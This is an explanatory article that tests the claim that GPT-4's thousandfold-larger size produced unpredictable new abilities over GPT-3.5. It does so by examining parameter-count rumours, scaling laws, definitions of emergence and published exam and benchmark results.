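# Does a thousandfold increase in a language model's connections produce unpredictable new abilities? The claim about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

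## The claim and the terms it uses

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from the American company OpenAI. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Repeating that step yields sentences, computer programs and answers to exam questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. People asked why GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on many tests.

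A popular answer, in its strongest form, runs like this. GPT-4 is GPT-3.5 with about a thousand times more connections. OpenAI changed nothing else that matters. The extra connections brought abilities that GPT-3.5 lacked altogether, and no one, however well informed, could have foretold them. That is four statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. GPT-4 has about a thousand times as many connections as GPT-3.5.
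2. Nothing else explains the difference between the two models.
3. GPT-4 has new abilities, as opposed to better versions of old ones.
4. Nobody could have predicted those abilities.

The size ratio is a question of fact, but it is hard to settle when the developer doesn't publish the figure. Showing that size is the only cause requires comparing networks that differ only in size. Whether an ability is new depends on what GPT-3.5 could already do, even if badly. The claim that nobody could have predicted an ability is much stronger than the claim that nobody did, and a single sound forecast of that ability, made beforehand, would refute it.

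The thousandfold figure was in print by the end of March 2023. *GPT-4 vs. GPT-3.5* (2023), a preprint without peer review, listed 170 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and 175 billion for GPT-3.5, although it also quoted OpenAI's refusal to disclose GPT-4's size. Journalists added the claim about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) described such models as now "big enough" to display "startling, unpredictable behaviors". In April the television programme *60 Minutes* presented the idea to millions of viewers, as Virtualization Review (2023) reported, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the programme that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box". A voiceover said that some systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language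 Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites that line as an exaggeration because scientific definitions of emergence have never included self-teaching.

None of these accounts makes the whole four-part claim. Quanta Magazine also reported that smaller models could show some of the same abilities if trained on good data. Scientific American's *What You Need to Know about GPT‑4*, a podcast episode from the month after the release, cited the volume of training data as well as size. A retelling that leaves out those qualifications would make roughly this claim.

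### Parameters, tokens and training compute

What popular accounts call a connection, researchers call a parameter: one adjustable number in the network, whose value comes from training. A tiny layer makes the idea concrete. Suppose the layer takes in three numbers and puts out two. Every output draws on every input, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 links, each with its own number, called a weight. Each output also has one number that the layer adds at the end, called a bias, which makes 2 more. The layer has eight parameters. Its first output is

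y1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + b1

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are three of the six weights and b1 is a bias. The network then passes y1 through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, and hands the result to the next layer. As Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out, a single artificial neuron does nothing mysterious. The nonlinear step does matter, however: without it, any stack of layers would collapse into the equivalent of one.

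Strictly speaking, only the weights are connections, but biases are a tiny share of the parameters in a large network. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights and only a thousand biases, so treating "connections" and "parameters" as the same thing does no harm. Some of the press coverage described parameters as connections between words, which is more misleading. The weights link units inside the network, and a typical weight doesn't correspond to any particular pair of words.

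*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the number of parameters in a transformer, the design behind the GPT models. The number is about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where width is the number of values the network carries for each piece of text. A transformer with ten times the layers and ten times the width therefore has about a thousand times the parameters.

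The pieces of text that the model takes in and produces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. In the data set that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Training starts with random parameters. An algorithm runs text through the network, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

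Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is roughly 6 × N × D. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the network. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needed about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters, used nearly the same amount because it was trained on about a quarter of the text.

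If a developer multiplies a model's parameters by a thousand and trains it on the same text, training compute also goes up a thousandfold. Comparing the two models therefore cannot by itself separate the effect of size from the effect of compute.

Next-token training produces a base model, and any training after that is called post-training. Post-training includes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well more probable. *GPT-4 vs. GPT-3.5* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as trained first to predict the next token and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The public first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after post-training, so a difference that users noticed could have come from either stage.

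### Loss and the scaling law

Researchers track next-token training by its loss, the average error of the model's predictions on a test text. The error for each token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, with the minus sign dropped. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero, so a lower loss means better predictions.

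Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When text was plentiful, the curve was L = (Nc/N)^0.076, with Nc a constant, which means that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that introduced Chinchilla, proposed a fuller one:

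L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can guess every next word of a text. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the penalty for limited training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

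Multiplying N by a thousand shrinks the parameter term to roughly a tenth of its size, since 1000^0.34 is about 10.5. The other two terms don't change.

How much this helps depends on the starting point. A model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens is close to GPT-3, for which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of between one and two tokens per parameter. For such a model, the three terms are 1.69, 0.06 and 0.25, which add up to a loss of about 2.00. A thousand times more parameters would lower it to about 1.95. On the same fitted values, a thousand times more text would lower the loss by nearly four times as much.

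These last figures are unreliable forecasts. The largest models used to fit the Hoffmann formula had 16 billion parameters, and 175 trillion is about ten thousand times that. The older Kaplan formula, which has no floor E, predicts that the same thousandfold increase would cut the loss by about 40 percent, while the Hoffmann formula predicts a cut of less than 3 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The "about a tenth" figure is more reliable, because the exponent on parameters barely changed when *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula. It came out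 at 0.35, while the exponent on text rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

A more basic limit is that the formula predicts loss, not specific abilities. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.95 whether the model can add three-digit numbers. Testing that requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. One common metric, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. The formula includes neither a benchmark nor a metric. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes the combination of a predictable overall loss and "unpredictable specific capabilities" as paradoxical.

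### Three meanings of "emergent"

Much of the argument over those capabilities turns on the word "emergent", which different writers use for different things.

One meaning goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that a large enough quantity of something can behave in a qualitatively different way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains the "different" as a matter of description. For example, a scientist can predict what a fluid will do from its pressure and flow, without following individual molecules. This meaning does not require an abrupt change.

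The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022). Starting from Anderson's essay, he defined emergence as qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale. His examples included uranium, which sustains a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. But he also included the specialization of labour, which grows gradually, and he used a separate term, "phase transition", for the sharp cases.

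Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cited both men and narrowed the idea to a test for a series of models. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. From here on, "emergent ability" has this meaning unless otherwise noted.

Most popular accounts use a different meaning, in which an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Scientific American explained the term to its listeners this way, using translation and arithmetic as examples. Its *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reported that such abilities had surprised even researchers who distrust the hype. Critics reply that the material may have been in the training text, since the web holds plenty of translations and worked sums even if no developer ever set translation as a task. In a conversation for Scientific American,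 the journalist George Musser conceded that one can always connect a model's response to its data, but said the achievement lies in how the model pulls things together.

In the remaining meaning, the ability appears suddenly and nobody could have predicted it. CSET observes that the short definition from Wei and colleagues mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although their argument relies on both. Wei and colleagues describe performance that stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They hold that extending the performance curve of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. This is more careful than the popular claim, because it leaves open whether some other method would work.

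An ability can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. CSET gives the example of a professional basketball player, who has skills that the same person lacked at age five but developed them all through small, gradual gains, with no sudden step. Wei and colleagues list instruction following as emergent because, in one set of experiments, instruction tuning helped only the larger models, but instruction tuning explicitly trains that ability. Conversely, even a very small model may learn where commas usually go without anyone teaching it a rule. A sudden change can also be predictable, as when water boils abruptly at a known temperature.

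If GPT-4 can do something that GPT-3.5 could not, that does not show that the ability appeared suddenly. Even a sudden rise in a score might have been predictable.

### The view that abilities grow smoothly

Some researchers doubt that anything sudden happens in the models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by a group at Stanford University, attributes the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric", a phrase CSET quotes. In this account, the underlying competence improves steadily as models grow. A model that gets most of a sum right is better than one that gets none of it right, but exact match gives both zero. When larger models begin to get whole answers right, the score shoots up, though the models are still improving steadily. A benchmark can have the same effect if its questions are about equally hard, because a steadily improving model will start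 to pass most of them at around the same point.

Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford group, told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring can make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They considered this explanation incomplete, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the magazine that a larger model may well have learned "something fundamentally new and different", but that researchers could not yet distinguish this from less exciting possibilities.

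Both camps accept that loss falls smoothly with scale and that scores on some benchmarks jump. They disagree about whether anything in the model changes abruptly when the score jumps and, if nothing does, whether researchers could have predicted the jump by measuring the right quantity in smaller models.

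## How many connections GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have

OpenAI stopped publishing the sizes of its GPT models after GPT-3. GPT-1, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, so a thousandfold increase did happen once in the series, over two generations. The training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

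There is no official count of the connections in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A table of GPT sizes in *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey from the month after GPT-4's release, lists both as "N.A." OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as grounds for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. According to *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article from release day, OpenAI said GPT-4 performed better because it was a larger model with more parameters. The popular claim is therefore right that GPT-4 has more connections, but OpenAI never said how many more.

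The size of GPT-3.5 is just as uncertain, and any ratio between the two models depends on both sizes. Most writers assume GPT-3.5 has 175 billion connections because OpenAI built it from GPT-3. *Application of artificial intelligence chatbots, including ChatGPT, in education, scholarly work, programming*, a review article, states this as fact. The assumption is reasonable, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it.

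Another figure, 20 billion connections, is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported that the figure came from a Microsoft paper on models that write code. The article guessed that OpenAI had compressed GPT-3 into a much smaller network, which would fit Turbo's higher speed and lower price. Microsoft is OpenAI's main backer, so its researchers might have known the number. But they later withdrew the paper, and the figure has no source that still stands. Even if it is correct for Turbo, it may be wrong for the model that ran ChatGPT in November 2022.

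### The 100-trillion rumour

The best-known figure for GPT-4, about 100 trillion connections, or parameters, came from the chip maker Cerebras Systems a year and a half before the model's release. In August 2021, Cerebras announced that a cluster of its chips could run a network with 120 trillion connections, a hundred times more than the largest networks of the day. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in Will Knight's Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years.

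Feldman was selling hardware that only enormous models would need, and he acknowledged that no model of that size existed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an investor in Cerebras, so Feldman could plausibly have talked to people who knew OpenAI's plans. He may have been describing a distant ambition and using the next model's name for it.

In September 2021 Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". It reached 100,000 views. In a later essay, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, Romero took part of the blame for what followed. His headline had dropped Feldman's "about", and he had changed "several years" to "a few years". Soon after the article came out, Altman denied the figure at an online meetup, but he asked the audience not to repeat what he said. Romero published a correction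 in April 2022.

*GPT-4 Predictions* gives one account of that meetup, in which Altman expected GPT-4 to be not much bigger than GPT-3 but to use far more compute. He also expected it to handle only text, but the finished GPT-4 accepts images too. His remarks are good evidence that OpenAI was not planning a 100-trillion-parameter model in 2021, but weaker evidence of what it eventually built.

The rumour spread most widely after the correction, once ChatGPT had made the subject popular and people began to share a chart with a small circle for GPT-3 and a vast one for GPT-4. Romero counted five million views for two such posts. In a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, Altman called the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4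 and AI text detectors*.

In March 2024, *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* still gave an estimate of around 100 trillion parameters, citing a software company's website, though it noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the number.

### Where "a thousand times" may have come from

A hundred trillion is about 571 times 175 billion, so the rumoured increase is well short of a thousandfold. The earliest source found for "1000 times larger" is the preprint *GPT-4 vs. GPT-3.5*, which Anis Koubaa of Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia posted on 24 March 2023.

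Koubaa cites no source for the figure of 170 trillion parameters in his table, and his chart plots GPT-4 at 1,700 trillion, ten times as many. In a closing statement he acknowledges using ChatGPT to "search for particular information", among other tasks, but doesn't specify which information. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the 170 trillion figure for GPT-4, citing Koubaa, when they described the models behind a vaccine chatbot in *VaxBot-HPV*. Another medical paper, *Evaluating prompt engineering on GPT-3.5’s performance in USMLE-style medical calculations*, gives a figure of "over 10 trillion".

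It is not known whether Koubaa was the first to claim a thousandfold increase, or where he got the figure. He, or someone before him, may have inflated the 100-trillion rumour or misread GPT-4's technical report. In that report, OpenAI said it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with "no more than 1/1,000th the compute of GPT-4". That ratio concerns compute, and the smaller models were test runs, not GPT-3.5. Koubaa describes the same experiment in his preprint. Feldman had also spoken of "1,000 times larger models" arriving within two years, in VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), but he meant AI models in general. No evidence links any of these to the popular claim.

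### Estimates since the release

Outsiders have tried to estimate GPT-4's size from information OpenAI published, including a curve of loss against compute in the technical report. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined that curve with the Kaplan scaling law, assuming that loss on computer code is comparable to loss on ordinary language, and estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. It also made an estimate assuming that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. That estimate was about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which the paper describes as a more realistic amount of text. The two parameter estimates differ about fifteenfold, so the curve alone cannot establish GPT-4's size.

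The other estimates come from people who claim, or seem, to have inside information. On the day Koubaa's preprint appeared, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), an article about Musk's break with OpenAI, stated in one sentence that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters. Semafor spoke to eight people for the article. Later retellings present all eight as sources for the number, but Semafor didn't say which of them, if any, supplied it.

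In June 2023 a more detailed estimate circulated, which gave GPT-4 eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Exploding Topics credits the estimate to the programmer George Hotz and reports that Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, "confirmed" it, but Chintala wrote only that he "might have heard the same".

The following month, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a paywalled article about GPT-4. According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), the firm put the model at around 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. This total matches the earlier leak, but the two differ on how OpenAI divided the parameters.

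In the free part of *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) inferred from GPT-4's speed and price that it must use only some of its parameters for each token. An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter for every token, so the chips have to read all of them from memory each time they produce a token. A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to two terabytes per token. Patel and Wong calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not read that much 33 times a second, the pace they set for the fastest readers. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on the older A100 chips, and at a low price.

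That reasoning depends on already accepting that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, because a much smaller dense model would also be fast enough. Patel and Wong base that figure on "many sources" whom they don't name.

The best outside support comes from Nvidia. At its conference in March 2024, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and a former OpenAI intern, then posted that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of the company's new Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so it has good reason to know what they run. But Fan could have been repeating a number already widely known in the field, and Windows Report notes that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the number.

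Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, gave a lower figure. He put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion connections, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The human brain has about 100 trillion, and Hinton's point was that GPT-4 knows far more than any person with a hundredth of the connections or fewer. He was therefore not arguing that a huge number of connections explains everything. He had not worked on GPT-4, and his range looks like an informed guess.

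No later disclosure has turned up. In September 2026, *GPT-4* (Thompson, 2023), a running collection of facts about the model, still listed 1.76 trillion connections and cited Semafor's article. It also describes the model as about 5.7 times bigger than GPT-3, a ratio that matches Semafor's figure of 1 trillion rather than 1.76 trillion. On present evidence, 1.8 trillion is the most likely total, although the reports supporting it may all come from a single leak.

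### The ratios, by total and by active parameters

The table divides each figure for GPT-4 by a figure for GPT-3.5.

| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Ratio | Where the GPT-4 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 trillion | 175 billion | 971 | *GPT-4 vs. GPT-3.5*, without a source |
| 100 trillion | 175 billion | 571 | Feldman in 2021; Altman denied it |
| 17 trillion | 175 billion | 97 | Loss curve, if GPT-4 is dense |
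| 1.8 trillion | 20 billion | 90 | Leaks, set against the withdrawn figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 1.8 trillion | 175 billion | 10 | Leaks and the Nvidia slide |
| 1 trillion | 175 billion | 5.7 | Semafor |

GPT-4 most likely has about ten times as many connections as GPT-3.5. Dividing the 17 trillion estimate for GPT-4 by the 20 billion figure for GPT-3.5 gives 850, which is close to a thousandfold, but neither number is reliable. The 17 trillion estimate is for a dense model, which later leaks contradict, and the 20 billion figure comes from a withdrawn paper.

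Even a factor of ten may overstate the difference, because it compares GPT-4's total parameters with GPT-3.5's. GPT-3 is dense, which means it uses all 175 billion of its parameters to process each token. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a small component called a router picks only a few experts for each token. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each would give GPT-4 222 billion active parameters (the ones used for a given token), plus those in any parts of the network that every token passes through.

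The rule for training compute from the previous section offers a rough check, since only active parameters do arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Jay's *DO YOU KNOW HOW BIG IS GPT-4?*, a second-hand list of the leaked details, gives 13 trillion training tokens. Dividing 2 × 10²⁵ by 6 × 13 trillion gives about 260 billion active parameters. This is close to the figure from the expert count, but the two may not be independent, because the compute estimate may draw on the same leaks. If these reports are roughly correct, GPT-4 does only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

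The name "GPT-4" also covers more than one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, has around 200 billion parameters, but cautions that the true number could easily be twice or half that. At 200 billion, it would be about the size of GPT-3.

### What a true thousandfold would take

A model with a thousand times GPT-3's connections would have 175 trillion. Suppose a developer trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, the proportion that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. It would need 3,500 trillion tokens of text, about 270 times the amount in the GPT-4 leak. If the model were dense, the compute would be

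6 × (1.75 × 10¹⁴) × (3.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP,

some 180,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. On Fan's figures, 2,000 Blackwell chips can train GPT-4 in 90 days. At the same efficiency, the larger model would occupy about 360 million of them for the same 90 days.

The developer could avoid most of this compute by using less text. Training on the 13 trillion tokens reported in the GPT-4 leak would take about 680 times GPT-4's compute. Training on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take only about 16 times GPT-4's compute, but according to the Hoffmann formula, such a model would hardly predict text better than GPT-3.

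A mixture of experts would reduce the arithmetic further, but the system running the model would still have to store every parameter. At two bytes each, 175 trillion parameters take up 350 terabytes, so a single copy of the model would fill the memory of more than 4,000 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

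## What GPT-4 could do that GPT-3.5 could not, and what was predicted

Whatever the ratio of their sizes, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the tests that OpenAI gave them both. The technical report from OpenAI compares the two models on more than thirty exams and problem sets written for people, and on seven benchmarks built for language models. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
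|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (grades 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths problems | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Leetcode programming puzzles, easy (out of 41) | 12 | 31 |
| Leetcode, medium (out of 80) | 8 | 21 |
| Leetcode, hard (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |
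| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (grades 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |

The AP (Advanced Placement) exams are American tests of university-level material for school pupils, and the GRE is an entrance exam for graduate school.

The gains are large but uneven. GPT-4 got the same grade as GPT-3.5 on seven exams. In three of those (art history, environmental science and psychology), GPT-3.5 already had the top grade, but on the English exams both models did poorly. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36, both about what random guessing would earn.

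OpenAI also showed people both models' answers to 5,214 real user prompts, without telling them which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged on its launch page that the difference can be subtle in casual conversation and "comes out when the complexity of the task reaches a sufficient threshold". This threshold is in the difficulty of the task, not in the size of the model as in the popular claim.

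The hard Leetcode puzzles are the only row in the table where GPT-3.5 scored zero, so they are the best candidate for an ability it lacked, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4 solved about 2.6 times as many puzzles as GPT-3.5 at both the easy and medium levels. If the same ratio held for the hard puzzles, GPT-3.5 should have solved about one. A model that solves one puzzle in 45 on average will solve none out of 45 more than a third of the time. GPT-3.5 may therefore have lacked the ability, or it may have had a weak form of it and solved none by chance.

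### How a pass mark makes an ability look new

The most famous result came from the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, so GPT-3.5 failed with 213 and GPT-4 passed with 298. GPT-4 would also have passed in Arizona, which requires 273, as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* pointed out.

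A pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. If OpenAI had built four more models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each scoring 17 points higher on the bar exam than the last, the six scores would be 213, 230, 247, 264, 281 and 298. With a pass mark between 264 and 281, the first four models would fail and the last two would pass. Anyone who saw only the pass or fail results would report a sudden new ability between the fourth model and the fifth. Both of the real models would have passed if the pass mark were 210, and neither would have passed if it were 300. The real path from 213 to 298 may have been much less even, but pass or fail results alone cannot show whether it was.

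AP grades work in a similar way. GPT-4 got a 4 in calculus by answering a little over half of the multiple-choice questions correctly and earning half the points on the written problems. GPT-3.5 got a 1, so the grades alone look like the difference between a pupil who knows the subject and one who doesn't.

OpenAI also reported the bar exam results as rankings, with GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 percent of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10 percent. The rankings are the least reliable part of the result. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for them in OpenAI's report, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The 90th percentile for GPT-4 roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, but most February candidates failed the exam the previous July, and they score much lower than July candidates.

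Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. Among people who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the written half. Martínez also doubted the written score, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays did not report using an official rubric or being trained as bar examiners.

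The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The two sides largely agree on the main point. A rise from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd is still very large, and Martínez calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive. He also accepts that GPT-4 could have failed only if the essay grades were wildly wrong.

Martínez also found that changing the prompt, without changing any of GPT-4's parameters, raised its score on the multiple-choice half of the exam. This result matters more for the question of new abilities. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5 percent when he told it what kind of exam this was and gave it some worked examples. Among July candidates, the first score is at the 70th percentile and the second is at the 95th.

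### A unicorn drawn in code

Exam scores may be the wrong place to look for new abilities, since an exam tests skills that its writers already had in mind. The best-known argument that GPT-4 had something new is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures as points, lines and shapes. Its code produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Bubeck nearly fell off his chair, and that he took the crudeness as a sign that GPT-4 "didn't copy it from the Internet."

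Drawing a unicorn this way requires knowledge of what parts a unicorn has, where they go relative to one another, and how to express that as coordinates. A model trained on text could not do it just by recalling a passage. The Microsoft group tried an early version of GPT-4 on many such tasks, including composing a short tune, and reported results close to human performance and often much better than ChatGPT's, without special prompting. If GPT-4 was combining skills from different fields in ways that ChatGPT could not, a table of exam scores would mostly not show it.

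The method has several problems. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and a striking drawing doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a fixed set of drawings. Other people could not repeat the tests because OpenAI never released that early version. Nobody outside OpenAI could search the training text for similar TikZ code, so the claim that GPT-4 didn't copy the unicorn is a judgement, though a plausible one for such an odd picture. Microsoft, as OpenAI's main backer, also had an interest in the answer.

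Colin Raffel, who worked with Wei on emergent abilities, also said in the same article that an earlier model may have failed only because it didn't understand the request. He doubts that anyone can yet separate a model's abilities from its ability to understand a prompt. He still thinks some models suddenly become able to perform a task "under the natural definition of performing the task", and someone who needs the product of two long numbers has little use for a nearly correct answer.

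Whether GPT-3.5 lacked an ability can depend on how the task is scored. *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) describes a demonstration that OpenAI gave to Fortune, in which GPT-4 summarised an article using only words that begin with G. Sutskever said that GPT-3.5 would have failed the task by using some words that didn't. That breaks the rule, but a model that keeps to G words for most of a summary already has a good part of the skill. Sutskever was also describing what he expected GPT-3.5 to do, and the article reports no test of it.

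Bubeck credits the quantity of training data as well as the number of connections. He calls GPT-4 a demonstration of what happens when someone trains a huge network on a huge quantity of data.

### What changed besides size

Two models give two points on a graph. A straight line, a gentle curve and a cliff can all pass through the same two points, so no comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, however careful, can reveal a threshold. That would take a series of models in between. Nor can the comparison single out size as the cause, because the two models also differed in other ways:

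- GPT-4 accepts images. This is an ability that GPT-3.5 lacked altogether, but OpenAI built it in deliberately, so it is no surprise of scale. It also explains little of the gap on exams. Without images GPT-4 still scores 298 on the bar exam, although its score on the quantitative part of the GRE falls from 163 to 157 (GPT-3.5 got 147).
- OpenAI mixed part of the GSM8K training set into GPT-4's training text, along with questions from another mathematics benchmark. It kept the test questions out, but a model that has practised on similar ones has an advantage. The report also lists step-by-step reasoning before the answer for GPT-4 and not for GPT-3.5. The jump from 57.1 to 92.0 percent is the largest on any of the seven benchmarks, and it is also the least clean.
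- Portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, got into GPT-4's training text by accident. OpenAI noticed and left BIG-bench out of its results. That was the right decision, but Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples of emergence from BIG-bench, so the comparison closest to the popular claim is missing.
- OpenAI rebuilt its training software over two years and used GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system. It then fixed bugs and, in its own words, improved its "theoretical foundations" before training GPT-4.
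- GPT-4 learned from more text. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Kahn that both the larger model and the larger amount of data seemed to have made it more accurate. OpenAI has not said what the text was or how it trained the model.
- GPT-4 went through about six months of post-training. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users and that OpenAI added examples of accurate question-answering.

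OpenAI's data allow a partial check on the last of these, because the company gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of the exams both before and after post-training. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0 percent. Scores on individual exams rose or fell by as much as 13 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out. GPT-4's high marks on multiple-choice exams must therefore come from the earlier stage of training rather than from post-training.

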